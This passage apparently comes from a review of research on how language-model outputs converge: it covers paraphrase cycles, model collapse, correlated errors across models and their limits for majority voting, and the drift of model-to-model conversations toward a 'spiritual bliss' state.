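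Attractors were strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. The difference was probably between 0.22 and 0.42. To test whether the cause was how much freedom the task gave the model, Perez and colleagues kept one instruction and varied only how much Llama 3 8B should change the text, from "very minor" to "radical" changes. More freedom produced stronger attractors for every property except length. Continuing a text also means that no model after the first sees the original, because each model passes on only its own continuation.

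The first rewrite in a chain can be a poor predictor of the final text. When models were told to take inspiration from the text they received, Mistral 7B's texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step but much more toxic after nine.

### Paraphrase cycles and the choice of words

When models repeatedly paraphrase a text, they can keep its meaning but still lose variety in wording. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds. The models usually alternated between two similar versions. In one chain, GPT-4o mini wrote that the filibuster in the US Senate "serves as a safeguard", then "acts as a protection", then "serves as a safeguard" again.

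Wang and colleagues scored how similar each version was to the one two rounds earlier, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average score was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B. For comparison, a text and its direct paraphrase would score about 0.32.

The instruction helps explain why the cycle has two steps. A model that must change the wording can't repeat its input, but it can return to the version before that, which it doesn't see. When the researchers also showed the model this earlier version and required a text different from both, the cycle grew to three steps. Other reversible tasks, such as translating a text into another language and back, also produced two-step cycles.

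The cycles continued even when Wang and colleagues switched at random between four prompts or alternated between four models. Replacing 5 percent of the words with synonyms after each round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, but swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. Different models also seem to move toward similar wording, since Llama 3 8B assigned higher probabilities to other models' paraphrases as the rounds went on.

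But the procedure itself favored repetition. In each round, the program generated ten paraphrases and passed on the most probable one, much like the maximizing learners who can exaggerate a small bias. When the program instead picked one of the ten at random, the cycles weakened with little loss of meaning.

Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, tested how the method of choosing each next word affects repeated rephrasing. They took 450 opening sentences from books, film scripts and news reports and had four models rephrase each one 50 times in succession. With greedy decoding, in which the program always takes the most probable next word, the chains soon repeated a sentence exactly or fell into a short loop. Qwen2.5 7B, for instance, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue." When the program instead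 drew words at random according to their probabilities, with some extra preference for likely ones, the chains produced many more different sentences.

The researchers then extended the random version to 500 steps with GPT-4o mini. The average chain produced between 104 and 163 different sentences, depending on the source of the text. Between 66 and 76 percent of chains were still producing new sentences in the last 50 steps, while only 5 to 11 percent had narrowed to three or fewer. But each chain kept returning to a core of about ten sentences. Any change of wording counted as a new sentence, so a chain could produce many without changing its meaning.

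Such constant movement is compatible with the theorem, but greedy decoding breaks one of its conditions, because a chain that enters a loop can never leave it. Another starting text may end in a different loop, so one loop provides little evidence about the model's whole prior.

Greedy decoding may also have affected an experiment with invented languages. In *Searching for Structure*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024) gave copies of Llama 3 70B random made-up words for groups of colored shapes. Pairs of copies used the words to communicate, and the researchers passed the more structured of the two vocabularies in each generation to the next. Over eight generations, the languages became easier to reproduce but more ambiguous. The share of items with a distinct word fell from 71 to 52 percent across the six chains. The researchers suggest that once a model had used a word twice by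 mistake, the repetition made the word more probable, and greedy decoding then kept selecting it. Some of the change also came from the researchers' choice of vocabularies and not from the model.

### Retraining on model output

In all of these experiments, the models' weights stayed fixed and only the text changed. When developers instead train models repeatedly on text written by models, rare words and constructions tend to disappear, a problem called model collapse.

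In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied this as a form of iterated learning. They had Llama 2 7B write 50,000 passages, trained a fresh copy of the original model on them, had that copy write the next 50,000, and continued for ten generations. Because each copy started from the original model, every generation began with the same prior, as the theorem assumes. If they had kept training the latest copy, changes in its weights would also have accumulated.

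The models increasingly replaced irregular verb forms with regular ones. The proportion of regular forms in a set of English verbs rose from 0.62 to 0.87, and late passages included "goed" and "swimmed". The rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32 percent of its original variety, while the most common quarter kept 88 percent. Mistral 7B showed the same patterns.

Guo and colleagues ran each condition five times with different random choices. A statistical measure of the distance between the runs fell from 0.042 at the start to 0.019 at the tenth generation. The runs therefore didn't drift apart by chance, but this is a weak test of whether different starting points converge. For a better test, the researchers compared chains that began with ordinary text and chains that began with artificially regular text. They scored how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar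 structures. The score fell from 0.41 to 0.31 in the chains that began with ordinary text and from 0.52 to 0.33 in the others.

They also estimated how fast the chains approached their endpoint by fitting an exponential curve to the change in each generation. The rate was about 0.18, meaning that each generation's change was about 16 percent smaller than the last. At that rate, a chain would complete 95 percent of its movement by generation 17. But the rate is approximate, because the experiment lasted only ten generations and they estimate elsewhere in the paper that convergence would take 25 to 30.

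Quality filtering halved the rate to about 0.09. A larger model scored each passage on whether a reader could use it to answer questions, whether it was consistent and whether a summary could preserve its meaning. Only the top 70 percent went into the next round of training. After ten generations, the score for consistent structure was 0.48, compared with 0.31 without a filter. Keeping a random 70 percent gave 0.33, so the benefit came from the choice of passages, not from having fewer of them. The filter brings in a judgment from outside the chain, much as evidence from the world does for human learners. It could also bring in the judge's biases, although a judge from a different model family gave nearly the same result. Ten generations are too few to tell whether filtering changes the endpoint or only delays it.

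Passing text through prompts has a more limited effect than retraining. A prompt chain leaves the model unchanged, so it can still produce its full range of responses to a new text. Retraining changes the model, so a construction that has disappeared from the training text becomes less likely in everything the model writes afterward. Prompt chains can also increase variety, as when GPT-4o mini turned one sentence into more than a hundred versions.

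### Whether the endpoint is a prior

Perez and colleagues define an attractor only as the point where repeated rewriting would stop changing a score, and they avoid calling it a prior. Their definition doesn't require models to reason like Bayesian learners. To show that the endpoint comes from the model, an experiment has to rule out other causes.

The instruction clearly has some effect, since changing it altered the strength of the attractors in the telephone game and the length of the paraphrase cycles. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes a similar result from earlier work, in which models repeatedly rewrote computer code to make it more readable and the pattern of convergence depended on the design of the prompt. But the instruction can't be the whole explanation. Perez and colleagues got similar attractors from all five versions of each instruction they wrote, and some models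 lengthened the text while others given the same instruction shortened it.

They also compared two models before and after post-training. Post-training lowered the attractor for length and raised the one for difficulty. The attractors for toxicity and positivity hardly moved, so those leanings may already have been present after pretraining. This is the most direct evidence from the telephone game that training determines where a chain ends, because the model changed while the instructions stayed the same.

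Loss of information is harder to separate from a prior. When a text leaves something out, the next model may fill the gap with its default answer, or it may just know less. Liu (2026) examined this with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*. Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules and invented names, so that the models couldn't rely on facts from their training. In the basic chain, eight agents each played once and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. All the rules could fit in a note, and agents who received the complete set almost always did well.

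All six models learned less in a chain than when one agent played all eight games and remembered everything. After eight agents, a chain did about as well as a single agent that had played two and a half to four games. Liu changed one part of the process at a time to find out why. The table gives the results for GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten games where its chains lost the most.

| Arrangement | What the next agent receives | What the writer of the note can read | Average score, out of 5 |
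|---|---|---|---|
| Basic chain | A 300-character note | The previous note and one game | 1.65 |
| Notes written from the full record | A 300-character note | The record of every game so far | 3.47 |
| Full record passed on | The record of every earlier game | No note | 4.29 |
| One agent throughout | Its own memory of every game | No note | 4.24 |

Replacing the agent made no clear difference as long as the new one received the full record. Shortening the record to 300 characters lowered the score by 0.82 points, and writing each note from the previous note lowered it by another 1.82. Liu selected these games because the losses were large, which probably exaggerates the effect. But across all 56 games, giving the writer the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points that GPT-6.1 Sol lost.

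Most of this loss seems to have come from missing evidence rather than a drift toward false defaults. In the later notes of GPT-6.1 Sol's chains, about half of the rules were correct, only 6 percent were wrong, and the rest were missing. Some rules become clear only after several games, and an agent that had seen one game often left out observations a later agent would have needed. Asking for a different kind of note, such as a list of what was confirmed and what was still uncertain, helped little.

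Liu's chains also kept improving on average, because every agent gained new evidence by playing. A chain that only rewrites text gets no new evidence, so whatever one step leaves out is lost unless a later model happens to supply it again. For agents that hand work to one another, Liu recommends keeping the full record and writing each summary from it, because a summary of a summary loses evidence even when every agent is the same model.

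## How alike different models already are before they talk

Each company chooses its own training text and methods, so models from different companies might be less likely to share a prior than copies of one model. Researchers measure how alike these models are by giving them the same questions separately and comparing the answers. Conformity and persuasion cannot explain any similarity, because no model sees another's answers.

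### Counting shared mistakes

How often two models agree is a poor measure of how alike they are. Two models that each answer 90 percent of questions correctly, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will agree on at least 81 percent of the questions just by both being right. How often they give the same wrong answer is a better measure, because a question usually has one right answer and several wrong ones, so unrelated mistakes will often differ.

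Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, counted how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. They used answers from two public leaderboards. Stanford's Helm had 71 models and about 14,000 questions with three wrong options each. Models that picked wrong options at random would match a third of the time, but the actual rate was 60 percent. HuggingFace's leaderboard had 349 models and about 12,000 questions, most of them with ten options. The models matched 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 12.7 percent expected by chance.

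Some pairs of models made nearly identical mistakes. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which probably builds on the other, gave the same wrong answer to 97 percent of the questions they both got wrong. For a Google model and one from the company Writer, the figure was 99.87 percent, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

A shared developer explains only part of the pattern. On Helm, two models from the same company matched about 2 percentage points more often than two equally accurate models from different companies. Accuracy made a bigger difference there. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13.5 points more often than two average models. On HuggingFace, a shared company added 6.6 points, a shared base architecture added 7.6, and the same increase in accuracy added about 5.

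The effect of accuracy suggests that models become more alike as they improve. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which matters when one model checks another's work. But strong models get most of the easy questions right, and the questions they miss may more often have a wrong answer key or one especially tempting wrong option. Part of the effect could therefore come from the questions.

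### The effective number of voices

How much a group gains by pooling its answers depends on how often its members err together and whether they then make the same mistake. The usual measure is the correlation between their errors, r, which is 0 if one model's error gives no information about another's and 1 if the errors always rise and fall together.

Suppose N models each estimate a number. Each model's errors have variance σ², a measure of how widely they spread, and the errors of any two models have correlation r. The variance of the group's average error is the sum of N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of rσ², divided by N²:

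variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)rσ²] / N² = σ² [1 + (N − 1)r] / N

If M models made fully independent errors, the variance of their average would be σ²/M. Setting the two variances equal and solving for M gives the number of independent models that the group is worth:

effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1)r]

The group counts as N models when r = 0 and as one model when r = 1. As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

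Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured r, the correlation between errors, using Fermi problems. These ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee the guests at a conference drank. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions and measured each error in powers of ten. The correlation was 0.906 between two answers from the same model and 0.591 between two answers from different models. With a correlation of 0.591, ten different models count as about 1.6 independent ones, and adding more models can't raise that number above 1.7.

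Forecasts can be even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The table shows the formula's results for these figures, using 0.2 as the human correlation.

| Whose errors | r | 2 members | 5 members | 10 members | 30 members | Limit |
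|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model answering repeatedly, Fermi problems | 0.906 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Different models, forecasts | 0.771 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.26 | 1.28 | 1.30 |
| Different models, Fermi problems | 0.591 | 1.26 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| Human forecasters | 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 3.57 | 4.41 | 5 |

When one model answers the same question repeatedly, its answers scatter around a wrong value. Averaging them removes the scatter but not the error in that value, so the extra answers add little. In the Fermi study, averaging 30 answers from one model typically reduced the error by 1.7 percent. The reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent if the answers had scattered around the truth.

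The formula assumes that all the models are about equally accurate and that every pair is about equally correlated. It also leaves out any bias the models share, such as a tendency to guess too high, which remains in the average no matter how many models are added. The Fermi figures come from fairly small open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with extended reasoning switched off, so r may be different for the strongest current models.

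### Majority votes

Many systems combine models' answers by majority vote instead of averaging them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. Individual accuracy ranged from 57.7 to 90.5 percent, with a mean of about 75 percent. If 15 models with that mean accuracy erred independently, a majority of them would be right on about 98 percent of the questions. The actual majority vote was right on 84.3 percent, below the 90.5 percent of the best single model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

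At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote fell short of that because models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote can't produce the right answer when most of the models choose the same wrong one. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models. It is a reasonable choice only for someone who can't tell which model is best.

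Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar shortfall with nine models from seven companies. The models had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent models. Their majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, about the same as the best single model at 71.8 percent. A simulation of nine independent models with the same individual weaknesses reached about 94 percent.

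When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent. Across three data sets, groups of ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent voters, while the models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5. Kohli simulated the groups of people by drawing from the 100 human answers to each question. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.456.

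Correlations between pairs of models can't show how often a whole group fails at once. Suppose three models each get half the questions wrong, and the errors of every pair have a correlation of zero. If the errors are fully independent, all three models fail on one question in eight. But if the third model is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong, every pair still has a correlation of zero, and all three fail on one question in four.

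*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models failed on the same 5.2 percent of the problems, while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2 percent. The observed rate rests on only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain. When every model is wrong, neither voting nor picking one model's answer for each question can give the right answer.

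### Questions without a right answer

Researchers can't count errors in responses to a request such as "write a metaphor about time", so they compare the responses' meanings. Software turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding and scores how similar two embeddings are, with 1 as the maximum. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They report detailed results for 25 models.

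In one study, the 50 responses a model gave to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8 for 79 percent of the combinations of model and prompt. The average similarity between two different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, for example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching".

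These figures look very high next to the 0.1 to 0.2 scored by responses to unrelated prompts, partly because two texts that answer the same prompt share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured this effect using responses shared by Jiang and colleagues. They compared pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them scored above 0.8.

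The lower end of the similarity range that Jiang and colleagues found between models is therefore about what responses with different ideas would score. The evidence that a single model repeats itself is stronger. Even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61 percent of their same-model pairs scored above 0.8, two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas.

Counting the ideas themselves gives clearer evidence that different models produce the same ones. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from three companies for metaphors about time, and 80.5 percent of the responses compared time to a river. Among 43 of the models in the original study, the figure was 90.2 percent. However, time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested. The river is also an ancient human metaphor for time, so the models may reflect how people write.

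Deciding between these readings would require a matching set of human responses. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some but suspected that a language model had written most of them. In a separate comparison cited by Kim and colleagues, Wenger and Kenett (2025) found that language models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do.

The prompt also affects how varied the responses are. Schaeffer and colleagues tried wordings that asked for something less obvious, for instance by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. With the strongest wording, the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the responses they could classify, but the number of different ideas did not clearly rise. A model can therefore give other answers even if one dominates when the prompt is plain.

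Models that respond similarly to open-ended prompts don't necessarily make the same errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on both. After controlling for accuracy, they found little or no relationship between how similar two models' responses were in meaning and how often the two gave the same wrong answer on ten benchmarks. A team that picks models because they write differently may therefore still get models that make the same mistakes.

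### Where the likeness comes from

Shared errors might come from similar training, but a faulty test can also produce them. If the answer key is wrong, every model that knows the right answer appears to make the same mistake. Fortuna and Bertalanič checked their answer key and flagged the answers to 5.5 percent of the questions as possibly wrong. Removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only about 5 percent, so a bad key was not the main cause of the shared errors in their test.

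Faulty questions matter more among those that nearly every model misses. Of the ten hardest questions in the Colombian benchmark, two referred to a document the models had not received, one depended on a court ruling too recent to be in their training data, and one had an answer option with contradictory figures. Scoring can also mislead. Chen's first grading program misread long-winded answers and understated the accuracy of one Llama model by 26 percentage points.

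Models' habits in choosing answer letters can also look like shared ignorance. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together. Ali gave 24 models 500 questions four times each, moving the correct answer to a different letter every time. The smallest Llama model chose "A" in 81 percent of its replies to the original order, so it seemed to know the questions whose answer was A. Beyond general ability, the strongest pattern across models followed the answer letters rather than the questions. When Ali counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in all four positions, little of the pattern remained, and what did remain depended on the smallest Llama model and a few near-duplicate models. Researchers should therefore rotate the options before they attribute a pattern to missing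 knowledge, though this result doesn't show that models' errors are independent.

A question may also have one wrong answer that would tempt almost anyone. To allow for this, Tieman and Markou replaced the usual chance level for each pair with an estimate, based on the other 36 models, of how often two wrong answers to a given question match. A pair therefore doesn't count as more alike for sharing a wrong answer that nearly every model gives.

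Tieman and Markou then tested whether models that write in similar ways share more errors than this new baseline predicts. They measured similarity using file compression. If two texts share phrases and structures, a program can compress them into less space together than separately. They subtracted the part of this saving that comes from length and from how often each character appears. On all ten benchmarks, pairs whose texts were less alike shared fewer wrong answers, though the average correlation between textual difference and shared errors was modest, at −0.22. Some of the similarity in errors therefore comes from the particular pair of models rather than from the questions.

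This baseline also removes any mistake that all the models learned from the same text. Human answers can help separate those mistakes from questions that are simply hard or misleading, since people should struggle with such questions too. Kohli grouped questions by how much the 100 people disagreed, and this explained only 7 percent of the gap between the actual vote and the vote expected from independent models, or 13.5 percent with finer groups. Even on questions where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones.

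All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. In about half of these errors, they called two sentences contradictory when most people did not. A shared prior would produce this kind of common lean toward one answer.

Comparing finished models cannot show whether a shared prior comes from pretraining or post-training. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that models from four companies made similar errors about the features of 300 writing systems, and attributes this to the web text all the models learned from. But the companies may also use similar post-training methods, and some models may have learned from text that other models wrote. To separate these causes, researchers could compare each model before and after post-training, as Perez and colleagues did for repeated rewriting, or train otherwise identical models on different text.

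### What mixing model families buys

Using different models is better on average than using copies of one. In the Fermi study, it lowered the correlation between errors from 0.906 to 0.591. When Fortuna and Bertalanič combined five models of similar accuracy, the error was 6.6 percent lower than the average error of teams that each used copies of just one of them. But the mixture did no better than copies of its best member, and none of 4,928 mixtures clearly beat a team made up of the most accurate model.

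Models from different companies can be as alike as models from the same company. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same company had an error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs, but the three most similar pairs were all of models from different companies. Claude and Gemini were the most alike, at 0.60. Manrique and colleagues found that models of similar ability gave similar answers, regardless of who made them.

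Lower correlation may also prevent fewer joint errors than it seems to promise. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between these errors, the joint rate is:

p₁p₂ + r √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose each model accepts 20 percent of false claims. With r = 0.36, both models accept 9.8 percent of them. Lowering r to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 percent, and lowering it to 0 reduces it to 4 percent. If each model accepted only 15 percent of false claims and r stayed at 0.36, both would accept 6.8 percent.

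The example is close to what Gorbett and colleagues measured in 15 open-weight models from five families. They used a simple classifier on each model's internal activity to judge whether the model accepted a claim. The average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the rate of joint acceptance fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another kind of classifier, the correlation was also lower for pairs from different families, yet joint acceptance was slightly higher, rising from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Pairing a model with one from another family helps little if the second model makes more mistakes.

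Choosing models by how differently they behave works somewhat better than choosing by company. Tieman and Markou used their compression measure to pick sets of five models and compared them with random sets of equal ability. Under majority vote, the selected sets gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about 10% fewer than the 12.7 from the random sets. The gain was small partly because the 38 models varied little, even though they came from 20 providers.

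## Where free conversations between models end up

Models that give similar answers to separate questions may still take a long conversation in different directions. The best-known example of where such conversations lead is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a May 2025 report on pre-release tests of the model. In one test, Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them no task.

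### The "spiritual bliss" state

Anthropic analyzed 200 conversations of 30 turns between copies of the same model, using open-ended instructions such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 percent of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank messages that stood for silence. The word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

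Anthropic gives a figure for the share of conversations that turned to consciousness, but says only that "most" reached the spiritual ending. Ko and Geiping, however, give "upward of 90%" as the share that went through the whole progression.

The state also appeared in automated safety tests that gave Opus 4 a task or role, where about 13 percent of interactions reached it within 50 turns. In one of these, an auditor was trying to elicit dangerous behavior, and the model began by laying out a darknet network and ended with a few lines of Buddhist terms. But copies that could end their conversation at any time usually did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but had not moved on to spiritual themes.

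Newer Claude models end these conversations differently. In April 2026, Anthropic compared several generations in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, again with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. Opus 4.1's conversations ended in bliss 32 percent of the time, but this ending disappeared from the 4.5 generation onward. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 most often ended by trading single emoji. In 55 percent of Mythos Preview's conversations, the copies remained coherent but kept returning to their inability to end the conversation. Consciousness was the main topic in 72 percent of Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5 percent of those of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) have no section on such conversations.

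### Small biases that build up

A common explanation is that each copy of the model slightly amplifies the other's tendencies. If each reply is a little warmer than the last, the conversation will move toward ecstasy even though neither copy would start there. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (June 2025) compares this to having an AI image generator repeatedly copy a picture, which tends to end in a caricature.

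Copies of a model talking to each other can amplify a tone instead of returning to their default. Suppose a message is warmer than the model's usual tone by some amount, and each reply multiplies that amount by g. If g is 0.9, only 4 percent of the extra warmth remains after 30 replies. If g is 1.1, the extra warmth grows 17-fold over the same 30 replies, unless the text reaches its maximum warmth first. A small difference in how a model responds to warmth could therefore determine whether its copies reach the bliss state, and might explain why that state disappeared between model generations.

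Researchers could test for amplification directly by giving a model messages at several levels of warmth and measuring whether each reply is warmer than the message it answers. Anthropic didn't report such a test. The early endings are consistent with amplification, which takes time to build up, but also with any other slow drift.

### Debates between copies and between different models

Ko and Geiping studied endpoints more systematically, in the experiment that produced the marijuana debate. They chose 20 topics, from the death penalty to Pokémon Go, and had two agents with opposing instructions debate each one. They ran the debates in self-play, where both agents were the same model, and with 17 mixed pairs drawn from seven models.

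Each message was converted into an embedding of 384 numbers, and the average embedding for its topic was subtracted so that the result reflected the speaker more than the subject. Debates between copies of the same model began close together in this space and then separated by model. The same thing happened when the agents had no assigned sides. When selected debates were run again, the models' last messages fell in similar regions.

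The regions are broad, however, and they overlap. To measure separation, Ko and Geiping took the average squared distance between one model's endpoints and those of its closest rival, then divided it by the spread of the model's own endpoints around their center. All eight models in this comparison scored between 1.50 and 4.08, and the researchers took a score above 1 as a sign of separation. But the score can't fall below 1, because the distance between two sets of points already includes the first set's spread:

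separation score = 1 + (rival's average squared distance from the model's center) / (model's own spread)

The fraction is more informative. It was below 1 for four of the eight models, which means the rival's endpoints were closer to the model's center than the model's own endpoints were.

| Model | Rival's distance / own spread | Spread across topics, last turn / first turn | Average pull toward partner |
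|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 3.08 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 1.39 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| Claude Haiku | 1.31 | 1.49 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.05 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus (10 turns) | 0.84 | 2.59 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.81 | 1.31 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.55 | 1.48 | 0.52 |
| Nemotron | 0.50 | 1.51 | 0.59 |

The third column shows whether a model's debates on different topics grew more alike. They did for three models, but for the other five, the last messages were more spread out than the first. Debates that end in a model-specific region therefore do not all lead to a single point within it.

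### Unequal pull

To find out whether different models moved closer together, Ko and Geiping compared each mixed debate with the two models' self-play debates on the same topic:

contraction = 1 − (distance between endpoints in the mixed debate) / (distance between endpoints in self-play)

Over 20 turns of debate, mixed pairs of models closed an average of 23.6 percent of the initial gap between them, and most of the gap usually remained. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano closed 68 percent of theirs, while Grok and Gemini Flash ended 1.3 percent farther apart.

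The last column of the table measures who moved. Let s_A and s_B be the self-play endpoints of models A and B, and let m be A's endpoint after debating B. The pull on A is the part of its movement that points toward B, as a fraction of the gap:

pull = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

A pull of 0 means A made no progress toward B's endpoint, and 1 means it covered the full distance in that direction. Claude Haiku moved least, at 0.27. Every partner moved toward Haiku more than Haiku moved toward that partner, although the difference with Qwen was too small to be clear. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67, but it debated only GPT-4o mini, so its score may reflect that pairing as much as the model itself.

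In mixed debates, GPT-4.1 nano moved 67 percent of the way from its own self-play endpoint toward GPT-4o mini's, and GPT-4o mini moved 30 percent of the way from the other end, so they almost met along the line between the endpoints. A third of the original distance still remained because both models had also moved off the line. Most movement off the line in the experiment was no larger than the normal variation between topics.

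Some of the pull may also be an artifact of how much a debate's last message varies from run to run. If a self-play debate ended somewhere unusual, the model's next debate would probably end closer to its average, and part of that change would count as movement toward the partner. A model would therefore tend to score above zero even if its partner didn't influence it. This may be why Grok's average pull was 0.52 although it and Claude Haiku closed only 2.3 percent of their gap.

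The text of the debates gives more direct evidence of influence. Another language model scored each message for traits such as flattery and agreement. In self-play, Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself the most, scoring 0.33, while Qwen was next at 0.12. Other models did this more when debating Haiku than in self-play. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen made their partners flatter more. Haiku's tendency to comment on the conversation doesn't seem to depend on the debate format, since Anthropic found that the conversation itself was the main topic in half of Haiku 4.5's free conversations.

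### When style converges and stance does not

After each turn, the agents rated six statements about their topic from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In mixed debates, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move toward neutral whichever side they were on. Some GPT agents assigned to oppose a proposal came to support it. Grok kept its strong stance even when the embeddings of its messages grew more similar to those of its opponent's messages. A measure of textual similarity would therefore have counted some debates as converging when the agents still disagreed.

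Across the debates, the average agreement score rose from 0.28 in the opening turns to 0.69 in the closing ones, on a scale where 1 is full agreement with the previous message. The share of rebuttals fell from 16 to 6 percent. Amplification of agreeableness would produce this pattern. But when Ko and Geiping had copies of a model discuss a topic with no assigned sides, their stances did not become steadily more extreme. Each model settled at its own level, with Grok on the supportive side and Claude Haiku slightly below neutral. If amplification occurs, it seems to affect tone more than opinion.

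### Bliss in other companies' models

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran free conversations like Anthropic's with models from several companies. Each model had five 60-message conversations with a copy of itself. A judge model assigned every conversation to one of six phases, and the researchers counted the last two, "spiritual/meditative convergence" and "symbolic compression", as bliss.

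Four of the seven models reached bliss within the first half of the conversation and stayed there: Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly remained in earlier phases. In one conversation, two copies of Grok followed an invented court case about a flood through a series of hearings. GPT-4.1 nano and Grok took a different path in each conversation, so copies of a model don't always end up in the same place.

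The result for Sonnet 4.5 conflicts with Anthropic's finding that bliss disappeared with the 4.5 generation. The two tests used different instructions, and Anthropic counted a narrower set of signs, such as affirmations in capital letters, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. A quiet exchange about gratitude and silence could count as bliss in the other test but not in Anthropic's. Reported frequencies are therefore hard to compare across studies.

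Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that the state reflects the dynamics of dialogue rather than a particular model. Models from four companies reached it, which supports this. But three models didn't reach it under the same instructions, so the dynamics must depend on how each model responds. The state may also appear across companies because their models learned similar responses from similar training text.

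### What conversation does to stated beliefs

The same researchers gave eight models two questionnaires that psychologists had developed for people. One has 42 questions about human nature, morality, knowledge and reality, with 119 possible positions. Without any prior conversation, there were 53 positions that either all eight models chose every time or none ever chose. All of them described the world as complex and the political order as unjust, for example, but only the DeepSeek and Qwen models endorsed collectivism. No human results exist for this questionnaire, so it isn't clear whether 53 is unusually high.

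The other questionnaire measures how good, safe, enticing and alive respondents believe the world is. On average, the models scored lower on all four scales than the 5,171 people who had already answered it. To look for the source, Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B before and after post-training. The pretrained version scored within the human range on three scales and just below it on "enticing". The post-trained version scored lower on "good", "safe" and "alive", close to the other models. Post-training may therefore create some of the leanings that models share, although this is only one pair of models and the pretrained version received the questions in a different format.

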